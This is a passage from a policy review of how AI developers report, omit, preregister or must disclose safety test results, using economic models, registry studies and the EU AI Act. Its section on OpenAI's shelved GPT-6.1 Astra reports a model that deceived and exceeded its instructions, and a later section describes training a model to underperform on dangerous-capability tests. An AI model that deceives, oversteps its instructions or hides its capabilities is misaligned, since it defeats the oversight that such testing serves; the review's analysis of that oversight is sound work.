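| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed set thresholds | None reported |
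| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None reported | Reported, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons-related risks, version unclear | Same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | None reported | A brief check of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None reported | None reported |

Google reported only tests with safeguards, the choice one would expect from a company that wanted only to look safe. Anthropic reported only tests without them, though the results were likely to look worse, probably because its safety policy depends on what a model is able to do. The pattern across companies seems to reflect different ideas of what a safety test is for more than a common strategy.

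Google's omission still mattered because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, its customers could retrain Gemini 1.5 on data of their choice, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Meta described some hacking tests as running "without guardrails", but the model in those tests kept refusing requests, so some safeguards must have remained.

Nobody outside Google knows whether it ran the missing tests and withheld the results or never ran them. This is the ambiguity in Dye's model. DeepSeek may have concealed results, or it may have done little safety testing, which a regulator might find more worrying. Neither company needed approval to release its model, so neither had much to lose by staying silent. Because this review covers models that are now old, it is better evidence of how differently companies behaved without a common rule than of what any of them does today.

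### Changes that developers do not announce

Outsiders can sometimes notice a missing test because the developer's safety policy promised it, but not if the developer has dropped the promise without anyone noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this might happen by collecting the public versions of twelve developers' safety policies and tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. For every change to what a commitment required, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

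Eight of the revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent by a strict standard, which counts a change as disclosed only if the account identifies the change and its direction. For about half of those 252, the developer had at least mentioned the right group of commitments. If such mentions count as disclosure, the silent share falls to 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and gave no account of any of them.

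Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes too, so the three-quarters figure doesn't measure how much the policies weakened overall. The more telling result is that 70% of weakenings were silent by the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions.

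Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as AI research advancing at twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the factor of two and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy of its policy showing every edit, but did not for its largest revision, to version 3.0. By the strict standard, 58 of the 86 changes in that revision were silent.

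Leaving changes out of a revision's summary differs from selecting or concealing test results, because both versions are public for most revisions and anyone with enough time can compare them. But few readers have the time, so a developer can benefit from making changes tedious to find. One innocent explanation is that people who summarize a revision tend to describe its main themes and overlook small edits. That would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. Zhu does not infer bad intent even from this difference, since the staff who write the summaries may just be proud of what they have added.

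The percentages depend on difficult judgments. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the initial classification and all of the independent repeat coding, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. In a sample of fifty changes, coding by two other Claude models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding. Under the models' coding, too, most changes to existing commitments were weakenings. The rates could therefore be off by several points, and human coders might disagree in ways that the models did not.

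### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

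A developer that wanted approval whether or not its model was safe would not have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave up a model that it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had already paused parts of its work on Astra in August because of concerns about cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

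The case is weaker evidence about other dangers. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interests here were partly aligned with safety. They would be less aligned if a model was pleasant to use but could help a few malicious people build a weapon. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models the week before, so it still had new products to sell.

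OpenAI explained the problem publicly only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. We do not know whether OpenAI would have done so otherwise, or how many models developers have dropped without anyone outside finding out.

Dropping a model that fails is good for safety, but it makes the published record harder to interpret. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which included staying within its authorized tasks more reliably. If a company releases only models that do at least as well as the last one, its reports will show steady progress even if half of the models it trains are worse. Someone who reads only those reports will overestimate how reliably the company can make a model safe.

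Failed attempts do not always weaken the evidence for a model that later passes. In the running example, safe models pass the test with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.2. Suppose a developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one from scratch, which has the usual 50% chance of being safe. The first model to pass is then 82% likely to be safe, however many failed before it. But if the developer tests the same model up to three times, 99.9% of safe models and 48.8% of unsafe ones eventually pass, assuming independent results. A model that passes is then only 67% likely to be safe. A retrained version of a failed model falls between these cases, so a regulator needs to know both how many attempts came before it and how much the developer changed.

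### What outsiders cannot count

Researchers could count Meta's private versions because the tests ran on someone else's website, where the public voted. Most safety tests run on the developer's own computers, so outsiders rarely know how many were run. The studies of model reports therefore cannot rule out selective reporting or show that it is common. Most exceptions come from evaluators who work inside companies.

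Better reporting standards do not automatically solve this. STREAM's checklist includes how many times a developer ran each reported test, which helps prevent developers from reporting only the best of several runs. But it does not include a list of tests that the developer ran and left out. A developer could meet every criterion for its three most favorable tests and never mention the others. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes another reporting format, warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of good testing.

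Independent testing could partly make up for not knowing N, because an outsider who repeats a test has no reason to report only the runs that favor the developer. But Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, perhaps because they had little access to other versions. Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or prohibited competitive uses in ways that could deter outside evaluators.

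Reviewers can grade only what companies publish, so a company with a detailed report exposes more faults than one with no report. Anthropic and OpenAI appear often in this section partly because they publish a lot. Counting criticisms would therefore be a poor way to rank companies, and it would give them a reason to publish less.

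## Does preregistering safety tests solve the problem?

A developer preregisters a safety test by recording, before it knows the result, which test it will run and how it will judge the outcome. This addresses a weakness in most of the evidence so far, because outsiders rarely know how many tests a developer ran. If a regulator can trust that the developer ran only the registered test, it knows that the developer didn't pick a passing result from several tests.

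Developers may want preregistration because regulators can stop trusting good results when developers choose which ones to report. In the running example, a regulator that believes developers quietly run the test up to three times approves no models, because a model that passes is then only 67% likely to be safe. If developers could show that they ran the test once, the regulator would approve the 55 models in every hundred that pass. The regulator gains much less than developers do. Its payoff rises from 0 to 5 per hundred models, because the harm from the 10 unsafe models it approves almost cancels the benefit from the 45 safe ones.

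Preregistration may help even if nobody enforces it. Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little, in *Pre-registration and private experimentation*, model a sender that experiments in private and can announce a plan beforehand without being bound by it. Without announcements, the game has many equilibria, which differ widely in how selectively the sender reports. The sender does worse in the most selective equilibria than in one that limits its freedom, and announcing a plan tends to lead both sides to the equilibrium that is best for the sender. This works only if both sides understand the plan the same way, which is hard in a field with few standard tests.

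Experimental economists have adopted preregistration largely by choice. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) found that the number of papers with a preregistered experiment in 19 leading journals rose from 7 in 2017 to 190 in 2023. Of the 519 researchers they surveyed, 86% had preregistered at least one study. The main motives were to signal credibility and to meet journals' requirements, but fewer than a quarter wanted their professional association to make preregistration compulsory.

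### What a plan lets the regulator do

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, ask which decision rules a regulator can use when a developer can withhold results but not forge them. Some tests produce no result for innocent reasons, so the regulator doesn't know which results exist and can't demand them all. As in Dye's model, a developer can therefore hide a result and claim that the test produced none.

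Whether or not a developer preregisters a test plan, it can leave out any result that would hurt it, so the regulator can use only rules under which reporting an extra result never hurts the developer. Without a plan, the regulator also can't use what the developer knows about which tests are feasible or informative, because a developer that has seen the results will recommend whichever test it passed. If the developer submits a plan before seeing the results, the regulator can use that knowledge by judging the developer by the plan it chose.

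Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with two tests. Each score is the model's true safety plus luck, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer obtains the first score 90% of the time and the second 50%. Suppose unsafe models have a true safety of 0 and safe ones 2, and the regulator wants to approve at most 5% of unsafe models. A single score must then exceed 1.64, or the sum of two scores must exceed 2.33. The next table shows the results under four rules.

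| Regulator's rule | Unsafe models that get approval | Safe models that get approval |
|---|---|---|
| Take whatever the developer shows at face value | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require both scores | 2.3% | 40% |
| Consider only the first score | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the developer name its tests in advance, then require all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

Under the first rule, a developer with two scores can show either one or both, so it has three chances to pass. The last rule removes those extra chances but approves nearly as many safe models. The differences between the rules grow with the number of tests. When Kasy and Spiess simulate ten tests, the first rule approves close to half of unsafe models, and the rule that requires every score approves fewer than 5% of even the safe ones.

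They prove that the regulator's best rule has two parts. The developer registers any plan that would approve at most 5% of unsafe models if every test result were available. The regulator then applies that plan and treats each unreported result as the worst possible. For example, a plan might cover two tests, each scored out of 10, and require a total of at least 8. A developer that reports only a 9 gets approval, because its total would be 9 even with a zero on the other test. A developer that reports only a 7 is refused whatever its excuse for the missing result, so the regulator never has to decide whether the excuse is true.

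This strictness discourages developers from registering tests they might not finish. In Kasy and Spiess's analysis of a study on how to motivate people to do a tedious task, a researcher who is sure of having both planned results has about a 52% chance of detecting an effect. If one result has only a 50% chance of being available and the other a 70% chance, the chance of detecting an effect falls to 32%. If the plan must also be simple, the best choice is to drop the result less likely to be available, which lowers the chance of detection to 26%. An AI developer with a release date might leave out a slow study with human volunteers, even if it would be the most informative test.

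The rule needs a regulator that can commit to it and reject a model. An evaluator without that power can only report that a registered result is missing. The rule also relies on the assumptions that nobody can fake a result and that the plan was registered before the tests were run. Both are doubtful for AI.

### When a plan encourages faking

*Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) drops the first of these assumptions. A researcher wants a journal to publish a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. The researcher gains 1 from publishing a true claim and 0.7 from publishing a false one, and so cares somewhat about the truth. Each experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time and reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.15. The researcher can also fake a success, which reduces the payoff by 0.75. The journal publishes any success, gaining 1 if the claim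 is true and losing 1 if it is false. Felgenhauer calls the journal's average payoff the publication quality.

Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four honest experiments and stops at the first success. The journal then publishes 99.8% of true claims and 59% of false ones, which gives a quality of 0.204. Preregistration allows only one experiment. If it fails, the claim is still 20% likely to be true, so publication is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 to the researcher. This is slightly more than what the researcher loses by faking, so the researcher fakes a success. The journal therefore publishes every claim, and quality falls to 0.

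Without preregistration, a researcher whose first experiment fails could also fake a result, but gains more by running another honest experiment. After a second failure, the claim is so likely to be false that publication is worth only 0.72, and faking is no longer worthwhile. Preregistration removes the option of a second honest experiment after the first failure, when faking is still tempting.

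The example depends on a very small margin. If faking cost 0.77 instead of 0.75, the researcher would accept the failure, and preregistration would raise quality from 0.204 to 0.3. The same would happen if publishing a false claim were worth less than about 0.69. The example therefore shows that preregistration can backfire, but not that it usually would.

In Felgenhauer's model, preregistration cannot lower quality if the developer wants approval just as much for an unsafe AI model as for a safe one, as in the running example. Without preregistration, and with the example's costs, such a developer would test until it passed or fake a pass, so quality would already be 0. If faking cost more than 1, preregistration would raise quality to 0.3. Preregistration can lower quality when developers have moderate scruples and would give up after several failures but not after one.

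Preregistration can also discourage research. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) considers a journal that could insist on preregistered experiments or also accept cheaper studies that researchers can manipulate. If experiments are expensive enough, the journal should accept the cheaper studies, because researchers will run experiments only if the journal promises to publish many uninteresting results. This matters less for automated AI tests, which developers would mostly run anyway, than for long studies with human participants.

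### What counts as faking an AI test?

Faking, in Felgenhauer's sense, is anything that produces a pass whether or not the claim is true. A developer can do this with an AI model without making a false statement, whereas inventing a score would risk exposure by its own staff.

The most obvious way to game a preregistered test is to train the model toward it. A developer that has registered 500 harmful requests can train its model to refuse those requests and close variants. The score is then genuine, and the developer has followed its plan exactly, but the score is weak evidence of how the model handles other requests. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the developer could train the model to do badly on the registered tasks without removing the capability. It could also register a weak method of eliciting the capability, or test a different version of the model from the one it releases.

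Some training of this kind does make a model safer. If the model learns to refuse harmful requests in general, the higher score is deserved. A reasonable criterion is whether the improvement also appears on similar tasks that the developer did not use in training. Without that comparison, a regulator can't tell whether a higher score is deserved.

In Felgenhauer's model, the deterrent to faking may be the punishment the researcher expects. A developer that forged data would face serious consequences, but one that trained its model too narrowly could say it was fixing a known weakness. AI developers therefore have little to deter them from faking, and preregistration works worst when the deterrent is weak. Even a little faking is enough to spoil the evidence. In the running example, the regulator should stop trusting a registered pass if developers turn more than about 3% of failing models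 into passing ones without making them safer.

### How much should a plan reveal?

A regulator may not want a plan to cover every feature of a test. *False Positives and Transparency* (Libgober 2022) models a sender who chooses several features of an experiment and a receiver who sees the result but not necessarily all the features. The receiver may prefer some features to stay hidden, even ones that contribute to bias, because a sender under suspicion may compensate with a feature that the receiver can see.

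Suppose a regulator can see how many tasks a test contains but not how hard the developer worked on elicitation. A developer that expects the regulator to suspect weak elicitation might add many more tasks to compensate. If the developer could preregister a mediocre elicitation method that the regulator would accept, it might not add those tasks.

This is a reason not to assume that every additional heading on a registration form helps, but it is a weak reason to leave out elicitation. Compensation works only if the developer needs to overcome the regulator's suspicion, and many AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval. Weak elicitation can also make a large number of tasks nearly useless, because adding tasks doesn't help if the testing method fails to draw out the ability.

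### A protocol for AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a detailed procedure for preregistering AI evaluations. Two of the ten researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

The protocol has six phases. The evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success, then choose their methods and specify the analysis, and then write a project plan. They end this third phase by submitting the plan to a repository that records the date. They collect the data, analyze them and draw conclusions only after submitting the plan. They then file a final report next to the original plan and explain every departure from it. For models still in development, Carro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which tests will track progress and which will judge the finished model.

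Evaluators can make the plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. Sharing it privately is useful for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a public plan could reveal too much.

Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on one hypothetical case and five existing studies, one of which tried to find prompts that make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. Applying the protocol to finished work shows that evaluators could have filled it in, and which details the original papers lacked. It doesn't show whether registering a plan would have changed anyone's behavior. As an example of preregistration in use, they cite UK AISI, which says that preregistration speeds up evaluations while maintaining quality. But UK AISI tests other organizations' models, so it has less reason than a developer to want a particular result.

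PREP-Eval is more lenient than Kasy and Spiess's rule because it allows any departure from the plan that the evaluators can clearly explain. This is sensible for research, where surprises are common, but it again lets a developer excuse a missing result. The protocol also deliberately leaves open how to decide whether to release a model. A regulator could use PREP-Eval's forms to record the plan and still treat every missing result as the worst possible one.

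Carro and colleagues warn that the protocol is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines and may not cover everything a large developer must do for its most advanced models. Evaluations of those models matter most for strategic disclosure, and developers often rush them before a release. But Carro and colleagues also consider preregistration most valuable where results will be evidence in audits and high-stakes decisions, so a regulator may have to make developers allow enough time for it.

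### What existing registries have achieved

Economics and medicine have had registries for years, and many researchers have used them badly. *Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List, 2020) examined the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials from its launch in 2013 to April 2019. Of 1,792 registered trials that began after the start of 2014, researchers had registered only 47% in advance and had posted a detailed analysis plan for only 11%.

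Many plans were also too vague to constrain anyone. Research assistants graded 300 of them from 0 to 5 for how precisely they defined the main outcomes. The typical outcome scored 2. The grading guide's example of a 2 was "number of fruits consumed", which doesn't specify which fruits or when they were eaten. Similarly, an AI developer that planned to measure "resistance to jailbreaks" could still choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark after seeing the results.

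Abrams and colleagues found working papers for 119 of the 300 trials. About a quarter of the papers added a main outcome that was not in the plan, and about a quarter left out one that was. Some of these changes probably had good reasons, such as new funding that allowed more measurements. But a reader could discover the changes only by comparing the paper with the plan. In a survey by Imai and colleagues from around 2023, 70% of economists said they made this comparison at least some of the time when reviewing a paper.

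Legal duties did not guarantee compliance in medicine. Abrams and colleagues cite Anderson and colleagues (2015), who identified 13,327 trials on the US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for which the law probably required results to be reported within a year. Results were reported on time for only 13.4% of them. Abrams and colleagues also cite Mathieu and colleagues (2009), who looked up 323 published trials from three fields of medicine. Researchers had registered only 147 (46%) before the trial ended and with a clearly described main outcome. Compliance may have improved since these studies, which are old.

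Some evidence suggests that registration limits bias where money is at stake. Oostrom (2020), also cited by Abrams and colleagues, found that legal requirements to preregister trials of psychiatric drugs may reduce the effect of a sponsor's funding on how effective its drug appears. A drug sponsor, like an AI company, profits from a good result, so this case is closer to AI safety testing than academic economics is.

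The economics registry also let researchers register after their trials had finished. Many seem to have done this on purpose. Of 231 researchers who registered several trials and were late at least once, 98 were late repeatedly, on dates more than three months apart. A researcher who waits can see the result and register only if it is good. Abrams and colleagues model this choice and find that banning late registration can increase the total number of registered trials, because researchers who would have waited must decide at the start whether to register. In their calibrations, the share of trials registered in advance at least nearly doubles, but researchers start fewer trials.

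### Private trials before registration

A ban on late registration works only if someone can tell when testing began. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial first, but an AI developer can privately test a model on its own computers, see that it passes, then register the test and run it again. The registration date doesn't show whether the developer already knew the result.

Private trials before registration help developers of unsafe models most when tests are repeatable, although repeatability is normally desirable. Suppose a developer can choose among ten tests, each of which safe models pass with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.2. If a model that passes a test once will always pass it again, the developer can try all ten and register one that the model passed. About 89% of unsafe models pass at least one, so a model that passes its registered test is only 53%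 likely to be safe. If the results of each run are instead independent, private trials don't help an unsafe model, which still has only a 20% chance of passing the registered run.

Hidden plans create a similar loophole. Carro and colleagues describe repositories in which a plan stays private until the researchers choose to publish it. A developer could file ten plans, run ten tests and reveal only the plan that led to a pass. A regulator would therefore need a numbered list of all the plans a developer has filed for a model, including abandoned ones. Even that list would omit unregistered tests, which a duty to disclose every result would cover.

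Carro and colleagues suggest that outside review can discourage people from registering tests they have already run. If reviewers ask for even small changes to the plan, the earlier results no longer match the plan. The deterrent is strong when a study takes a year, but much weaker when the developer can repeat it in a few days. Reviewers would help more by changing the tasks themselves, since the developer would not have tried the new ones.

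Registering before the model is trained also helps, because a developer can't run private trials on a model that doesn't exist yet. But it could still try the test on earlier versions, and it would have months to train the new model toward the registered tasks. If it registers after training has finished, it can't train toward those tasks, but it has had time for private trials. The developer could make later changes to the model detectable by filing a digital fingerprint of it with the plan. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and altering the files would change the code.

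Sealed test sets address both problems. An outside body writes the tasks and keeps them secret. Before the model is tested on them, the developer registers its elicitation method, the pass mark and the model's fingerprint. The developer can still practice on similar public tasks, but it can't choose test tasks that the model happens to pass. The outside body needs new tasks whenever a developer might have seen the old ones. It also needs a secure way to run the test, because a developer that runs it on its own computers could record the questions.

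Logs of computer use could directly reveal private trials. Abrams and colleagues propose that researchers attach the paperwork they already file with ethics boards to their registrations, which would add detail with little extra work. The closest equivalent at an AI company is probably the record of which jobs ran on its computers and when. An auditor could compare this record with the registered plan and ask about any earlier runs of the same test.

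Such logs are hard to interpret because a developer runs its models constantly for training, research and ordinary products, and a test of a few hundred tasks uses very little computing power. An auditor would need to know what each job did, not just how much computing power it used. Even the developer may struggle to search its own records, as Anthropic did with its fourth break-in.

But a log can be useful even if it misses some private trials. Felgenhauer recommends making trials before registration expensive, and a risk of punishment does that. If an auditor would detect one private trial in ten, a penalty more than ten times the developer's expected gain would make the trial unprofitable.

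## Would a duty to disclose every result help?

A full-disclosure mandate would require an AI developer to hand over all its test results, including those from tests it never registered. If developers obey it, they cannot choose which results to report, and the regulator no longer has to guess how many exist.

A duty to disclose every result helps the regulator a lot in the running example. The regulator approves nothing if developers can run the test three times and report only a pass. If it sees all three results, it can approve the models that passed every time, which are 99% likely to be safe. Out of a hundred models, it approves about 36 safe ones and fewer than one unsafe one. Its payoff rises from 0 to 35, compared with only 5 when developers preregister a single test.

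Much of the demand for a duty to disclose every result comes from medicine. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, recalls that critics accused GlaxoSmithKline of withholding data linking its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behavior in teenagers. A Cochrane review concluded that Roche had withheld trial data to make its influenza drug Tamiflu look more effective. Several drug companies have since pledged to register their trials and report the outcomes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* compares AI with clinical trials and aviation, where it argues that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting have stabilized information in ways that private incentives do not.

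A mandate might also reduce outright fraud. Gall and Maniadis (2019), whom Herresthal cites, find that preventing researchers from reporting selectively also discourages them from fabricating results. But in Felgenhauer's example, a researcher limited to one honest experiment turned to faking.

### When the developer stops looking

The regulator's payoff of 35 depends on the developer running all three tests, but the developer would rather run one. Under the mandate, it gets about 37 approvals per hundred models if it runs three tests, but 55 if it runs one, because one pass is then enough. So the developer runs one test, and the regulator's payoff is 5 instead of 35.

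Herresthal shows that a duty to disclose every result can leave the regulator worse off than no duty, even if tests cost nothing. In the model, the regulator decides whether to keep a product on the market or withdraw it. The regulator and the developer each have a standard, which is the lowest probability of safety at which they want to keep the product. The developer's standard is lower than the regulator's but above zero, so if the evidence were bad enough, the developer would want to withdraw the product too.

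Suppose the product is 70% likely to be safe, the regulator's standard is 60%, and the developer can test for one period at most. At any moment, testing may settle the question for good. Conclusive proof arrives at a rate of 2 per period if the product is safe and 1 if it is unsafe, so by the end of the period it has arrived for 86% of safe products and 63% of unsafe ones. Since proof comes faster for safe products, waiting without any proof is a bad sign. After a time *t* without proof, the odds that the product is safe are

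(0.7 / 0.3) × e⁻ᵗ.

These odds fall to the regulator's standard of 60% at time 0.44. If no proof has arrived by the end of the period, the product is only 46% likely to be safe.

When the regulator can observe testing, the developer can safely test until time 0.44, because the regulator will keep the product even if testing yields no proof. If the developer stops then, the product stays, but if it continues and finds no proof, the regulator withdraws the product, even though a developer with a standard below 46% would still want to keep it.

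Whether the developer continues or stops at time 0.44 depends on its standard. The product is then 60% likely to be safe, and a safe product has about a 33% chance of yielding no proof in the time left. Continuing therefore loses a safe product in about 20% of cases and gets rid of an unsafe one in 40%. That is worthwhile only if getting rid of an unsafe product is worth at least about half as much to the developer as keeping a safe one, which corresponds to a standard of about 0.33. A developer with a lower standard stops, having caught only 36% of unsafe products.

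If testing is hidden, the same developer keeps testing until the end of the period. It reports any proof that the product is unsafe, because it too wants an unsafe product withdrawn, and otherwise says nothing. The regulator accepts this because a product is 86% likely to be safe when the developer stays silent, well above the regulator's standard. The developer now catches 63% of unsafe products, and both sides are better off.

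With a standard between 0.33 and 0.46, the ranking reverses. This developer tests to the end whether or not the regulator can observe the testing, so secrecy produces no extra evidence and only lets the developer withhold some. The regulator withdraws every product without proof of safety when testing is observable, but unknowingly keeps a group of products that are only 46% likely to be safe when testing is hidden.

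The next table shows the results for a hundred products, 30 of them unsafe. A standard of 60% means that, for the regulator, keeping a safe product counts as 1 and withdrawing an unsafe one counts as 1.5.

| Developer's standard | Testing | Unsafe products withdrawn | Safe products withdrawn | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Observable | 11 | 0 | 86 |
| Below 0.33 | Hidden | 19 | 0 | 98 |
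| 0.33 to 0.46 | Observable | 30 | 9 | 106 |
| 0.33 to 0.46 | Hidden | 19 | 0 | 98 |

A mandate makes hidden testing observable. It therefore helps with a fairly careful developer but backfires with a less careful one, the kind people usually have in mind when they propose a mandate.

### How far this applies to AI

The argument for hidden testing works only if the developer acts on its own bad test results. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some AI developers do, at least for some kinds of problem. But if a developer wanted to keep its product on the market regardless, like the one in the running example, and the regulator was already willing to allow that, the developer would run no tests with or without a mandate, so a mandate would neither help nor make things worse.

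Whether a duty to disclose helps also depends on what the regulator does by default. In Herresthal's main model, hidden testing can benefit the regulator only if the regulator starts out willing to keep the product. A regulator that starts out unwilling loses nothing by requiring every result, because the developer has to find good evidence anyway. The objection to mandates is therefore most relevant where developers can release models without approval, as they usually can.

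A mandate would not discourage searches in which finding nothing is good news. Many AI safety tests are of this kind, unlike the one in the example. If a team spends weeks trying to make a model sabotage its user's work and fails, everyone becomes more confident in the model. Herresthal notes that when finding nothing is good news, the developer would always continue testing, and hidden testing could never be better for the regulator.

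Other AI tests produce scores that build up gradually in either direction, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. Herresthal finds that hidden testing can again be better for both sides when the evidence is of this kind. The developer fears a result that is just worrying enough to alarm the regulator but not the developer itself. Such results are most likely when little time is left, because a short period of testing seldom changes anyone's mind by much. With plenty of time, the evidence will probably show the truth clearly, which both sides want. So a developer that must disclose every result may test freely in the early months, then stop as the release date approaches if its results are good enough by then.

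### When tests take money and staff

Tests cost nothing in Herresthal's model. When tests are costly, a mandate can discourage them for a different reason, which Herresthal traces to several earlier papers, including Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. If testing is optional and disclosure is voluntary, a silent developer looks as if it has something to hide, and it can avoid that suspicion by testing and publishing the results. A mandate removes the suspicion, and with it this reason to test.

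Suppose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a test costs the equivalent of 0.1 points, and the developer's payoff is the regulator's estimate of its score, minus the cost of any test. Under a well-enforced mandate, the regulator gives an untested model 0.5. Testing would lead to the same estimate on average, but the developer would also bear the cost, so nobody tests. If disclosure is voluntary and testing is hidden, the regulator can no longer give 0.5 to a developer that stays silent, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model. If it did, a developer could test secretly and reveal only scores above 0.5, gaining 0.125 on average for a cost of 0.1. In the end, every developer tests and discloses its score. Their average payoff falls to 0.4, so developers would prefer the mandate, but the regulator learns every score when disclosure is voluntary.

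Polinsky and Shavell (2012), also in Herresthal's review, reach a similar result for a firm that can pay to find out how harmful its product is. The firm values the information under either rule but will pay more for it when disclosure is voluntary, which can make society better off.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty* (Henry, 2009) considers a researcher who decides in advance how much costly research to do. The researcher does more when nobody can observe that amount, and the decision-maker is better informed as a result. Suppose a regulator expects a developer to run 20 tests, but the developer submits only 15 results. If the regulator can see that only 15 tests were run, it has no reason to suspect that any results were withheld. If it can't see how many were run, it assumes that the developer ran all 20 and withheld five unfavorable results.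 The developer can avoid this suspicion only by running all 20. Herresthal notes that the researcher in such models would benefit from being able to commit to full disclosure.

All these findings assume that regulators are suspicious enough when developers do not report test results. Students in laboratory experiments were not suspicious enough, and if regulators make the same mistake, voluntary disclosure gives developers less reason to test than the theory predicts. As with preregistration, the cost of testing matters mainly for long studies with human volunteers.

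### How strictly to enforce a mandate

If a mandate discourages testing, enforcing it more strictly may discourage testing further. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that imperfect enforcement can be the best policy, as Herresthal reports. Under moderate monitoring, all firms may run trials while only some disclose negative findings. Under stricter monitoring, some may stop running trials. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 developers would get a bad result if they tested. If all 100 test and lax enforcement reveals half of the bad results, the regulator learns of 15. If strict enforcement reveals 90% but 60 developers stop testing, the regulator learns of about 11.

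The same three economists had found in 2009 that adding a compulsory trial registry to a voluntary database of results produces full transparency but reduces investment in research.

When the developer's standard is low, Herresthal's model also favors inspecting the complete records of some developers at random when testing ends. If the standard is 0.2, a developer tests to the end as long as its chance of inspection is no more than 31%. The regulator's payoff can then reach 101, compared with 98 if it never inspects and 86 if it always does. But if the chance is even slightly above 31%, the developer stops at time 0.44 and the payoff drops to 86. For a developer with a standard of 0.1, the limit is 11%. Aiming for the best inspection rate would be risky because a regulator rarely knows a developer's standard this precisely.

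### Adding a duty to test

A regulator that can require tests does not face this dilemma. If the developer in Herresthal's example must test for the whole period and reveal everything, the regulator's payoff is 106 whatever the developer's standard is. In the running example, a duty to run all three tests secures the payoff of 35. So the main objection to a disclosure mandate applies only when the regulator does not also require tests.

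A regulator without the power to require tests could instead promise to be lenient. In Herresthal's example, suppose the regulator commits to withdrawing the product only if there is conclusive proof of danger. The developer then has no reason to stop testing early, even if the results are public, and the regulator's payoff is 98, the same as with hidden testing. For AI, the regulator could promise that a developer who voluntarily looks for a problem and finds weak signs of one may keep its model on the market while it investigates. The regulator would have to keep this promise even when it would rather withdraw the model.

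A duty to test also needs a usable penalty. Regulators sometimes ask drug companies for further studies as a condition of approval, but Herresthal cites evidence that companies often don't carry them out or don't release all the findings. Peter Lurie of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, explained that the American drug agency could respond only by taking the drug off the market, which would often harm patients. A regulator could face the same problem with an AI model that many businesses rely on, so it needs smaller penalties that it would actually use.

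A duty to disclose every result would also have to define what counts as a result. AI developers constantly test unfinished versions of their models, and one review at Anthropic covered 141,006 runs. No regulator could read all of that, and a developer could hide a bad result in it. A more practical mandate would require a complete list of tests, with the model version, date, number of runs and score for each, and let the regulator ask for the underlying records. The regulator would then know how many results there were without having to read them all.

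### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the Code of Practice or in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

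The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires developers that sign the Code to evaluate a model throughout its life cycle, using methods that are at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code doesn't name particular tests. Developers also define their own levels of risk, though the provisions METR quotes require these levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

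The developer gives the results to the Commission's AI Office in a model report. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are a good defense against selective reporting if the developer really draws them at random, but five is very few. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random runs have only about a 5% chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more. The public receives a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

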